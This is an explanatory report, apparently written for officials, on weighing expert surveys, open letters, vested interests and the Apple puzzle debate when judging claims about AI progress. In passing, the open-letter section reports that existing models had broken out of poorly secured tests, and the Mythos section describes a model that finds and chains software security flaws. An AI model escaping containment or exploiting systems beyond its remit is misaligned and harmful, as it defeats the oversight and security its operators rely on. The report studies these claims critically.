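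The question is also a forecast of the panel's future opinion, which can be hard to report accurately. In 2025 the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) compared this to confusing a prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote with a 55% chance of winning, and the institute changed its report.

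LEAP has an advantage over one-off surveys because it questions the same people again. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at level 8, and credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% moved by no more than one level in nine months. Even one level can be a large change, since it separates credit cards from electricity. The most common top choice among the superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

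The same survey shows that agreement among groups does not always give an official several separate pieces of evidence. Experts, superforecasters and the public all predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be between three and four hours by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups could see the same published record and seem to have added a similar amount to it, so their agreement was weak evidence of how fast the record would rise.

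### Who counts as an expert

Survey results depend partly on whom the organisers invite. AI Impacts chose people by their publications, which would leave out company staff who build the largest models but do not publish. The AAAI represents a field older and wider than deep learning, including people who work on logic and automated planning. Policymakers cannot tell from the 76% figure whether these people's distance from scaling makes them less informed about it or less likely to share the assumptions of those who work on it.

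People also choose fields based on what they already believe. A student who thinks neural networks will soon stall is less likely to spend a career training them, and someone who expects very powerful AI soon is more likely to work on its dangers. A survey of either group would partly measure the opinions that brought people into the field.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that governments should widen their idea of expertise. They separate "transformationalists", who think AI will change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. In their view, the two camps disagree mostly about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technologies keep accelerating or level off. Knowing how today's models work does not settle those questions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award,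 computing's highest honour, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

Their case is strongest for claims about society and weaker for claims about test scores, on which AI specialists did somewhat better than generalists in the 2022 tournament. A background in history does not protect anyone from bad extrapolation either. Fisher and Severini describe how Henry Adams, a historian of technology, modeled progress on the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that it would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

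An official can split a claim about AI limits into parts and ask different people about each. For the claim that AI will not replace most legal assistants by 2030, machine-learning researchers, including company staff, can estimate which tasks models will complete by then. Cognitive scientists can advise on whether success on a test shows the ability that lawyers need. Economists can address how quickly law firms would change their hiring. A single poll of all these people would average answers to questions that most of them have never studied.

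### Open letters

A survey's organisers can report how many people they invited, even when few reply, but an open letter lists only those who signed. A reader cannot tell how many others refused, ignored the request or never saw it. Four hundred signatures would be about 2% of the number of researchers that AI Impacts emailed for its 2023 survey. Energetic organisers could collect that many whether 5% or 95% of the field agreed with them, so the number alone hardly helps an official judge how widely a view is held.

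Political leaders have nonetheless treated open letters as the view of a whole field. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" when he proposed new international measures. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the statement as the uniform view of experts, when experts were deeply divided.

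Mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. A working group of 16 had drafted it over eight months, after a conference of about 60 people, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It had just over 130 signatories at its launch (Gizmodo, *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*), and the number later reached 2,616 and then 4,443 (Leiden Declaration, *Signatories*). Signatories include doctoral students and a professor of theoretical physics. Later signatories could see who had signed before them, so the growth from 130 to 4,443 does not represent thousands of independent assessments.

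Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and advises them to consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases. An official could easily have read this as a prediction that AI would not soon produce important mathematics, but by the end of November AI had solved two Millennium problems.

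The signatories described the technology as of May 2026 and made no such prediction. They urged professional bodies to prepare in case someone claimed a major result "using unconventional means". Their practical advice also held up reasonably well. Dismissing the Riemann announcement as hype would have been wrong, but an official who called a few specialists would have learned within a day or so that the proof had passed its checks.

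In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). He has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The letter is a policy demand, and a researcher who expected AI progress to stop next year could consistently sign it, because existing models had already broken out of poorly secured tests. It would therefore be a mistake to count its signatures as 400 votes against a claim that AI will plateau.

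A very large number of signatures usually means that the organisers invited non-experts to sign. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Under the letter's terms, the ban would end only once there was public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe. A government that adopted this wording would have to decide who counts as a scientist and how many of them must agree to make a consensus.

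A July 2026 letter from economists makes a useful comparison with a survey on nearly the same subject a month earlier. Axios reports that the letter, "We Must Act Now", on AI's economic effects, had more than 200 signatories at its launch, including 16 Nobel laureates, and soon approached 2,000. The survey, by *The Wall Street Journal*, asked 16 leading economists about jobs. Eight expected AI to cause no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

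The survey is so small that, even if the newspaper had picked its economists at random, eight out of 16 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 25% and 75%. But it shows a division that nobody could have detected from the list of signatures. The two results need not conflict, since an economist could expect AI to destroy and create equal numbers of jobs and still want the government to prepare for the upheaval.

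### Why groups stay apart after hearing each other

Experts disagree about AI for reasons besides having seen different evidence, so bringing them together to share it may not settle their disputes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the sources of disagreement about AI using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews scientists and technology executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and identified pairs of premises that could not both be true. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

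Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human existence usually diverged first over causes or forecasts, not current facts. Current facts made up about 39% of their premises but only 19% of the points where their arguments first diverged. Claims about causes accounted for 40% of those points and forecasts for 26%. In the debate about jobs, forecasts accounted for 48%. Values mattered more when guests discussed whether an AI companion can replace human company.

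LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Yampolskiy makes a limit claim, comparing permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep the dangers manageable. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how gradually its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

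The method is limited because one podcast host chose the guests and the models compared people who in many cases had never spoken to each other. The study therefore cannot show which differences a conversation would have cleared up. Koçak and colleagues cite a collaboration in which opposing experts talked for months and still converged little. It appears to be the project that Karger described, so the two accounts should count as one piece of evidence.

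Technologists and economists are just as stubborn. According to the abstract of *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), a talk by the entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu, economists expect growth to continue at around 2% a year, while many leading AI researchers expect humanity to be building structures around stars before long. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Added to ordinary growth of 2%, the lowest figure would make an economy 1.2 times as large after ten years, and the highest 16 times as large.

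Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose author sides with the sceptics, observes that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they may disagree because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

Reasonable people can agree about new evidence and still end up further apart. Say an economist gives a 1% chance that AI will cause explosive growth by 2040, because growth stayed fairly steady through electricity and computers. A technologist gives 50%. A new result appears, and both agree that it is four times as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. The economist moves to about 4% and the technologist to 80%, so the gap between them widens from 49 percentage points to 76.

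Three more independent results of the same strength would bring the economist to 72% and the technologist to over 99%, so evidence can eventually close the gap. Until then, a ministry that brings the two sides together should ask each participant for a starting probability and the reasons for it, as well as a final probability. If two advisers differ mainly in where they started, a historian's account of how earlier technologies affected growth will help the minister more than another briefing on AI.

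AI Frontiers traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test. Officials can ask both sides what each assumption implies for next year's figures instead of counting economists.

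## Interests: who gains if the claim is believed

The heads of AI companies make some of the best-known forecasts about AI, and they gain when investors and customers expect rapid progress. When a novice has no other way to choose between experts, Goldman advises trusting the one who does not stand to gain. Medicine offers good evidence on how much such interests matter, because companies and public bodies often fund research on the same kinds of product.

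### How money affects honest research

Goldman cites a comparison of studies that examined whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Researchers reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers who made the comparison later softened their conclusions about costs after looking at analyses of six new cancer drugs.

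Published evidence can favor one side without anyone lying. A drug company can pay for studies of the drugs it expects to do well, or leave a disappointing result unpublished. A researcher who hopes for a good result may search harder for mistakes when the result is bad. An AI company can likewise publish the benchmarks on which its model does best, and a critic can publish the questions the model fails, and every score may be accurate.

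A rough calculation shows how little an official might learn from a favourable company-funded study. It assumes that the nonprofit-funded studies were always right, so that 38% of the drugs were poor value. It also assumes that the companies funded studies of equally good drugs, and that their researchers never criticised a drug that deserved praise. To criticise only 5% of the drugs, those researchers must have let about 87% of the bad ones pass. A company-funded study that doesn't criticise a drug should then raise an official's estimate of the probability that the drug is good value from 62% to only 65%. One that does criticise the drug would settle the question. If the companies in fact picked better drugs to study, the bias would be smaller and their favourable studies would be more informative.

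Most other reviews reach similar conclusions. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a Cochrane Collaboration review of 48 papers, which found that studies with industry sponsors more often reported that a treatment worked and less often reported harm. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses experiments on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 funded entirely by the drinks industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

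Research on infant formula is a partial exception. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reports no significant link between funder and conclusion. But 80% of the 40 industry-funded trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of the 11 trials funded by other bodies. With only 11 trials in the second group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

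Sheldon Krimsky, who studied financial conflicts in science at Tufts University, says in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the effect of these conflicts appears across a population of studies and does not determine the result of any single one. An official who learns that a chip company paid for a forecast therefore doesn't yet know whether the forecast is false. The head of Google DeepMind had a product to sell, and his Millennium forecast was still nearly right.

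An interest can justify giving a claim less weight, and in the extreme case none. If a company would predict rapid progress whatever it privately believed, its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an official should keep the opinion they held before hearing it. Moving towards the opposite opinion is a common mistake when people find out who is paying. The belief may also have come before the interest, since someone who expects powerful AI soon has an obvious reason to found an AI company.

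### The Commission President's forecast

At the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said she did not know how close machines that can reason were (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). But in February 2025 she told a summit in Paris, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She also announced €50 billion of public money for AI investment. Critics later obtained the sources for her forecast.

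By May, von der Leyen was saying "we" where she had earlier said "some". In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU had committed 90% of the current one in advance, and she used AI and natural disasters as examples of change that nobody can plan for. She named no source for the forecast in either 2025 speech.

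The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning group, requested official documents to find out what the forecast was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to the Italian newspaper L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people. Three run companies with a direct stake in AI: Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips. The fourth was Bengio, a professor in Montreal.

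On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In their letter, which *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces in part, they called it "unscientific and inaccurate". They wrote that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which they described as marketing. That passage does not mention Bengio. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) also lists only the three executives.

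The missing name matters because, without it, every outside source appears to have a commercial interest. Bengio does not run an AI company of that kind. He still has an interest, because he helps lead LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, and worries about advanced AI help such organisations raise money. His published view was also more guarded than von der Leyen's sentence. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), his slides for an EU conference that September, listed reasoning among the main gaps between existing systems and general intelligence, while noting "outstanding progress over past year".

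The four names may not show what von der Leyen or her speechwriters had relied on. The Irish campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. A spokesperson replied that staff use AI with human oversight. If staff used a chatbot to look for supporting statements after the request arrived, they were defending the forecast, not recording where it came from. Anyone who asks a government for its sources should also ask when it collected them. Science|Business also found that an article the Commission had cited for a claim that AI increases patents did not mention any effect on patents.

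According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission told reporters it was not predicting that human-level AI would arrive the next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That is a much safer claim than the one in the speech.

### Whether the forecast came true

Von der Leyen's "next year" was 2026. If "human reasoning" means working through a hard, well-defined problem to a correct answer, the two Millennium proofs show that AI did more than approach it. By that definition, her forecast was right, though too cautious about mathematics.

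"Human reasoning" can also mean the whole range of human thinking, including deciding which question is worth asking and noticing that a plan makes no sense. In that sense, the forecast was premature. For example, models still could not design a useful test for METR. Von der Leyen could reply that she only said "approach", and nobody can say how close that has to be.

The scientists' complaint about sourcing was fair, because a head of government or of the Commission should check company forecasts before presenting them as an official expectation. Their complaint about accuracy has held up poorly on the first reading. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But AI had reached the olympiad gold-medal score four months before the letter. That result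 did not prove the forecast, but it was evidence for it that did not depend on anything Altman or Huang had said.

### Interests on both sides

Developers need investors to pay for training runs long before the models earn anything, so they gain from the belief that the next model will be far better. Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers, so it profits whichever of them succeeds. Both would lose money if investors came to believe that scaling had stopped working.

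Critics gain from the opposite belief, though usually less. A writer with a book or newsletter about AI hype would lose some readers by announcing a change of mind. Academics compete for grants, and researchers working on alternatives to language models benefit if funders think language models have reached their limit. Researchers funded to work on language models have the opposite interest. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, reported that more than 200 scientists and scholars had by then signed the letter. Kris Shrishak works for the Irish campaigning group, and Abeba Birhane runs a university laboratory on AI accountability. Both oppose much of the Commission's AI policy, so it helps their case if the policy's technical assumptions are wrong.

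Officials also have positions to defend. Shrishak and Birhane quote the Commission's plan for AI, in which the next models are "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities", and report that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. A Commission official who came to doubt the leap would also have to doubt the spending. A government that has decided against regulating AI can face the opposite pressure, because its decision is easier to defend if the dangers are unlikely.

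Comparing the sums at stake is not enough to show who is more biased. A professor who has argued for 20 years that neural networks cannot reason may find it as hard to change their mind as an executive with shares. A ministry could learn more by copying the drinks research. It could collect old forecasts about AI that have dates attached, sort them by the forecaster's employer, and check whether company staff tended to expect too much and critics too little.

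A company's interest changes with the claim. A developer that tells investors its model will soon do a lawyer's work may tell a court that nobody should rely on the model for legal advice. A company also benefits if regulators believe a claim about its model's limits, such as that safeguards prevent the model from helping anyone build a weapon. An official who assumes that AI companies always exaggerate what their products can do will be too trusting of claims like that.

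### Company heads who ask for a slowdown

American judges normally exclude second-hand statements, but they can admit one from an absent witness if it was so damaging to the witness's own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. By the same logic, a warning about AI from someone who sells AI deserves more attention than the same warning from a campaigner.

In September 2026 several company heads appeared to give such warnings. In an essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Elon Musk said Amodei was right, and Altman said regulation and standards were not ready for further development. The calls followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a leading Anthropic researcher, who told the BBC there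 was a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future".

Others saw a business motive. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If he is right, a slowdown that bound every company would save each of them money without any of them losing its place in the race. Rules that large companies can afford may also keep smaller rivals out, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful advertises its power. China's foreign ministry called the talk "fearmongering".

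How strong a company's warning is as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to issue it without believing it. Suppose a company would issue the warning 60% of the time if it believed the danger was real and, because of the publicity, 30% of the time if it did not. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the warning brought only losses, so that an unworried company would issue it 3% of the time, the ratio would be 20. In both cases the warning is evidence of what the company believes, but the company could still be wrong, because sincere people inside it can share the same mistake.

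A company also gives up nothing by asking for a slowdown if it expects governments to refuse. President Trump refused, saying that China would catch up. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that he had been inclined to see the calls as purely performative, but then decided that it almost didn't matter, because neither the United States nor China would slow down.

Actions are harder to fake than words. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. The company reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received such access, although it can still require some redactions. A company that was inventing its safety worries would have little reason to let outsiders read its internal discussions of them. Coxon also made a sacrifice by giving up a job, although a person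 who resigns in public can gain an audience.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided that the courtroom exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a statement that actually damage the speaker, not everything said around them. The same distinction applies to Amodei's essay. His proposal to slow down could cost Anthropic money, which makes his worry more believable. But his prediction that models will soon reach critical levels of capability helps the company attract money, so it needs separate support, such as time horizons or scored forecasts.

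### Anthropic's claim about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software first. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, according to Anthropic and its partners, Mythos can scan vast amounts of code on its own, find unknown security flaws and chain them together.

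Anthropic had both something to gain and something to lose from its claim. The announcement made Mythos famous, and banks and governments wanted access to it. But Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access, and by mid-June US authorities had forced it to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. To judge how much revenue Anthropic's own restriction cost it, an official would need to know how many customers it could have served otherwise. The partners' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they depended on Anthropic for access and could not easily contradict it.

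European officials were poorly placed to check Anthropic's claim. By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models, while OpenAI had offered access to its own new model, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Officials had to rely on the claim itself, the interests behind it and the evidence Anthropic chose to publish.

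In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. In April 2026 Mythos could exploit known flaws as well as the existing trend predicted for a model in about November.

Officials who had dismissed the announcement as advertising would have been wrong about exploitation, the more urgent part because it shortened the time defenders had to install repairs. Those who believed all of it would have been too confident about discovery. Anthropic had the same interest in both halves of the claim, so officials could not have judged from that interest which half would hold up, and someone had to test each separately. Until the review appeared, the sensible response was to take precautions worth having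 even if Anthropic had exaggerated, such as pressing hospitals and power companies to install security updates faster.

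## Claims that AI models cannot reason

Outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account of Mythos on trust. In the disputes below about whether language models can reason, each side published its methods and arguments, so an official could read the whole exchange. These disputes offer a test of how much novices can learn from how well experts answer each other. Goldman thought they could learn something, while Grundmann thought almost nothing.

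### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fail at simple puzzles once the puzzles become long enough. The researchers chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually, and because developers might already have trained the models on well-known mathematics questions.

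| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
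| Blocks world | Restack N blocks into a given order | Roughly in proportion to N |

The team compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly, and also tested other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The direct versions did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both scored close to zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

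Two further results seemed to show a deeper problem. Once the puzzles passed the point where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. They also did no better when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Other people soon turned this into a much stronger claim. According to VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*, the maker of an AI writing tool declared that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, presented the result in Communications of the ACM as *A knockout blow for LLMs*. Yet Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

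### Whether the answers were too long to write

Critics first objected that the models had run out of space to write out their answers. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the answer. Eight discs take 255 moves, 12 take 4,095, 15 take 32,767 and 20 take more than a million.

Each move takes perhaps ten tokens in the format Apple required, so the answer for 12 discs is about 41,000 tokens long and fits within the token limit, while the answer for 13 discs is about 82,000 and does not. If a model also writes out every move once while solving the puzzle, the largest puzzle that fits has 11 discs. The critics were therefore right about the biggest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 discs from a revised version of their paper.

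But the collapse came at about eight discs, where the answer takes some 2,500 tokens, or 4% of the token limit. The models also typically made their first illegal move early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached.

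The most widely shared rebuttal nonetheless blamed the limit for the whole collapse. Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated the length of an answer as

tokens ≈ 5 × (2^N − 1)²

Opus and Lawsen squared the number of moves because they thought Apple's format made the models write out the full sequence again at every move. Apple's instructions asked for a complete list of moves with each solution a model considered, which takes far less text. The formula also contradicts their conclusion that seven or eight discs would fit into 64,000 tokens. For seven discs it gives 5 × 127², or about 81,000, so by their own reasoning the limit should have stopped the models at six.

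### An impossible puzzle and a joke

The rebuttal's first author, "C. Opus", was the AI model Claude Opus 4. The second author, Alex Lawsen, then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes his explanation of why so few people noticed. A researcher had told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality.

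In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke". The description was fair, but one of the rebuttal's objections was correct. Apple's river-crossing puzzles used a boat for three people when there were four or more pairs of actors and agents. Mathematicians had already shown that six or more pairs cannot cross with such a boat, so the models had received zero on puzzles that have no solution.

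Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised version, explaining that the best boat size changes at that point, which makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. They do not say outright that the dropped puzzles had no solution. They also note that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection does not affect that part of their finding.

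*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On river crossings that had a solution, the model could handle 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. This case is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can shuttle back and forth, taking another pair over each time. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

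They also asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not matter. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. The critics had therefore found a real mistake in the other puzzle, but Apple's Tower of Hanoi results did reflect a weakness in reasoning.

### What the weakness amounts to

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, repeated some of the Hanoi tests and read the models' output. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he reports that from nine discs upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, then give the correct general method followed by a wrong list of moves. This explains why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. Chan suspects that Apple's team had not looked closely at the transcripts.

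Chan thinks failing to write out a thousand moves without a slip is very different from being unable to reason. He doubts he could do it himself, and says he would write a short program instead, as the models can. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded programs. They compare the test to a mathematics exam that students must do by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether they understand the method.

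Small error rates compound quickly in a task that allows no mistakes. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99.5% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. It will solve the puzzle with five discs (31 moves) about 86% of the time, with eight discs 28% of the time and with ten discs 0.6% of the time. If only whole answers are marked right or wrong, the model's accuracy will seem to collapse, although it is equally reliable at every move.

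*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disc puzzle, shuffling the disc labels so that the models could not recite a memorised answer. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors were accumulating. One of Apple's results fits less well. Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but lasted past move 100 with ten, whereas a steady error rate should produce the first mistake at about the same point in both. Some of those early failures may be the abandoned attempts that Chan saw.

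The same issue affects a larger test from April 2026. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. They had expected a model with genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, so they took the sudden drops as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But their description of the Tower of Hanoi includes the formula for accumulating errors and notes that it produces a sharp collapse, so a sudden drop is consistent with either pattern matching or accumulating errors.

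Research from the same month suggests the opposite. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeeded on planning puzzles, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro kept performing well when the researchers disguised a puzzle's structure. The length of its written reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps, and it did not give up as the models in Apple's study had.

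### What the models do with a tool

Engineers have found two ways to keep errors from accumulating. The first is to divide the task into small pieces. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this with the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. A single model would almost certainly have failed within the first few hundred moves.

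The second is to let the model write and run programs. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a test that no model could have memorised. They generated a random logical formula with many terms and asked the model to work out each next term from fresh data and the terms already found. Each step requires using all the previous ones correctly. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the list of terms grew, and it collapsed sooner for small models than for leading ones. When the models could write and run code, accuracy did not collapse, even for small models.

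Apple's narrower finding, that models working unaided lose track of long, exact procedures, still held well into 2026. The broader claim that such models do not reason at all is hard to defend now that a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

An official could have learned much of this in June 2025 by asking both sides what the models would do if they could run code. Chan said they would write a program that solves the puzzle in under a second. Apple's team did not deny this, and noted in their revised version that standard programs for these puzzles probably exist in the training data. Both sides expected the same behaviour and disagreed about whether to call it reasoning. A ministry buying a system that can run code could have set the dispute aside, but a hospital that wanted a chatbot to follow a 200-step checklist without tools would have had good reason to take Apple's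 result seriously.

### Who seemed to be winning in June 2025

Goldman's test of dialectical superiority favours the expert who better rebuts the other side. In mid-June 2025, it favoured Lawsen's joke rebuttal over Apple's paper. The rebuttal offered a confident explanation for each of Apple's main results, with formulas, a table and a small experiment of its own, and Apple had not yet replied. Guerrero worried that a coach could train an expert to produce such answers. Lawsen produced them with only a chatbot, so officials should now expect fluent rebuttals to any technical claim within days, whether or not the claim is sound.

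The other signs were not much more useful. Apple's team had stronger credentials in this field than Lawsen, yet he and Claude were right about the river crossing. The two sides' interests gave no clear reason to trust one over the other, since Apple was testing other companies' models and the rebuttal's first author was a model from one of those companies. There was also no consensus to follow.

It would have helped to pick out the parts of the argument that an outsider could check. Nobody in a minister's office could judge whether a model "reasons", but an assistant could have worked out how many moves eight discs require and seen that they fit easily within the limit. The assistant could also have asked Apple whether every puzzle had a solution, and at which move the models usually went wrong. These checks would have exposed the main error on each side.

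The exchange also improved with time. Critics found the impossible crossings within days, and Apple's team changed its tests and published replies to the main criticisms. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues released a first version of their paper the following month, separating the valid objections from the invalid ones. An official who could wait until the autumn would have had a much better account than the one in the June newspapers. Apple's researchers did fairly well by Anderson's standard, because they responded to objections instead of repeating the original claim.

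### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved a barrier, which Apple's team had only inferred from experiments. They wrote in *Computational Brain & Behavior* that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto disputed the proof within months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which sets out the argument before criticizing it.

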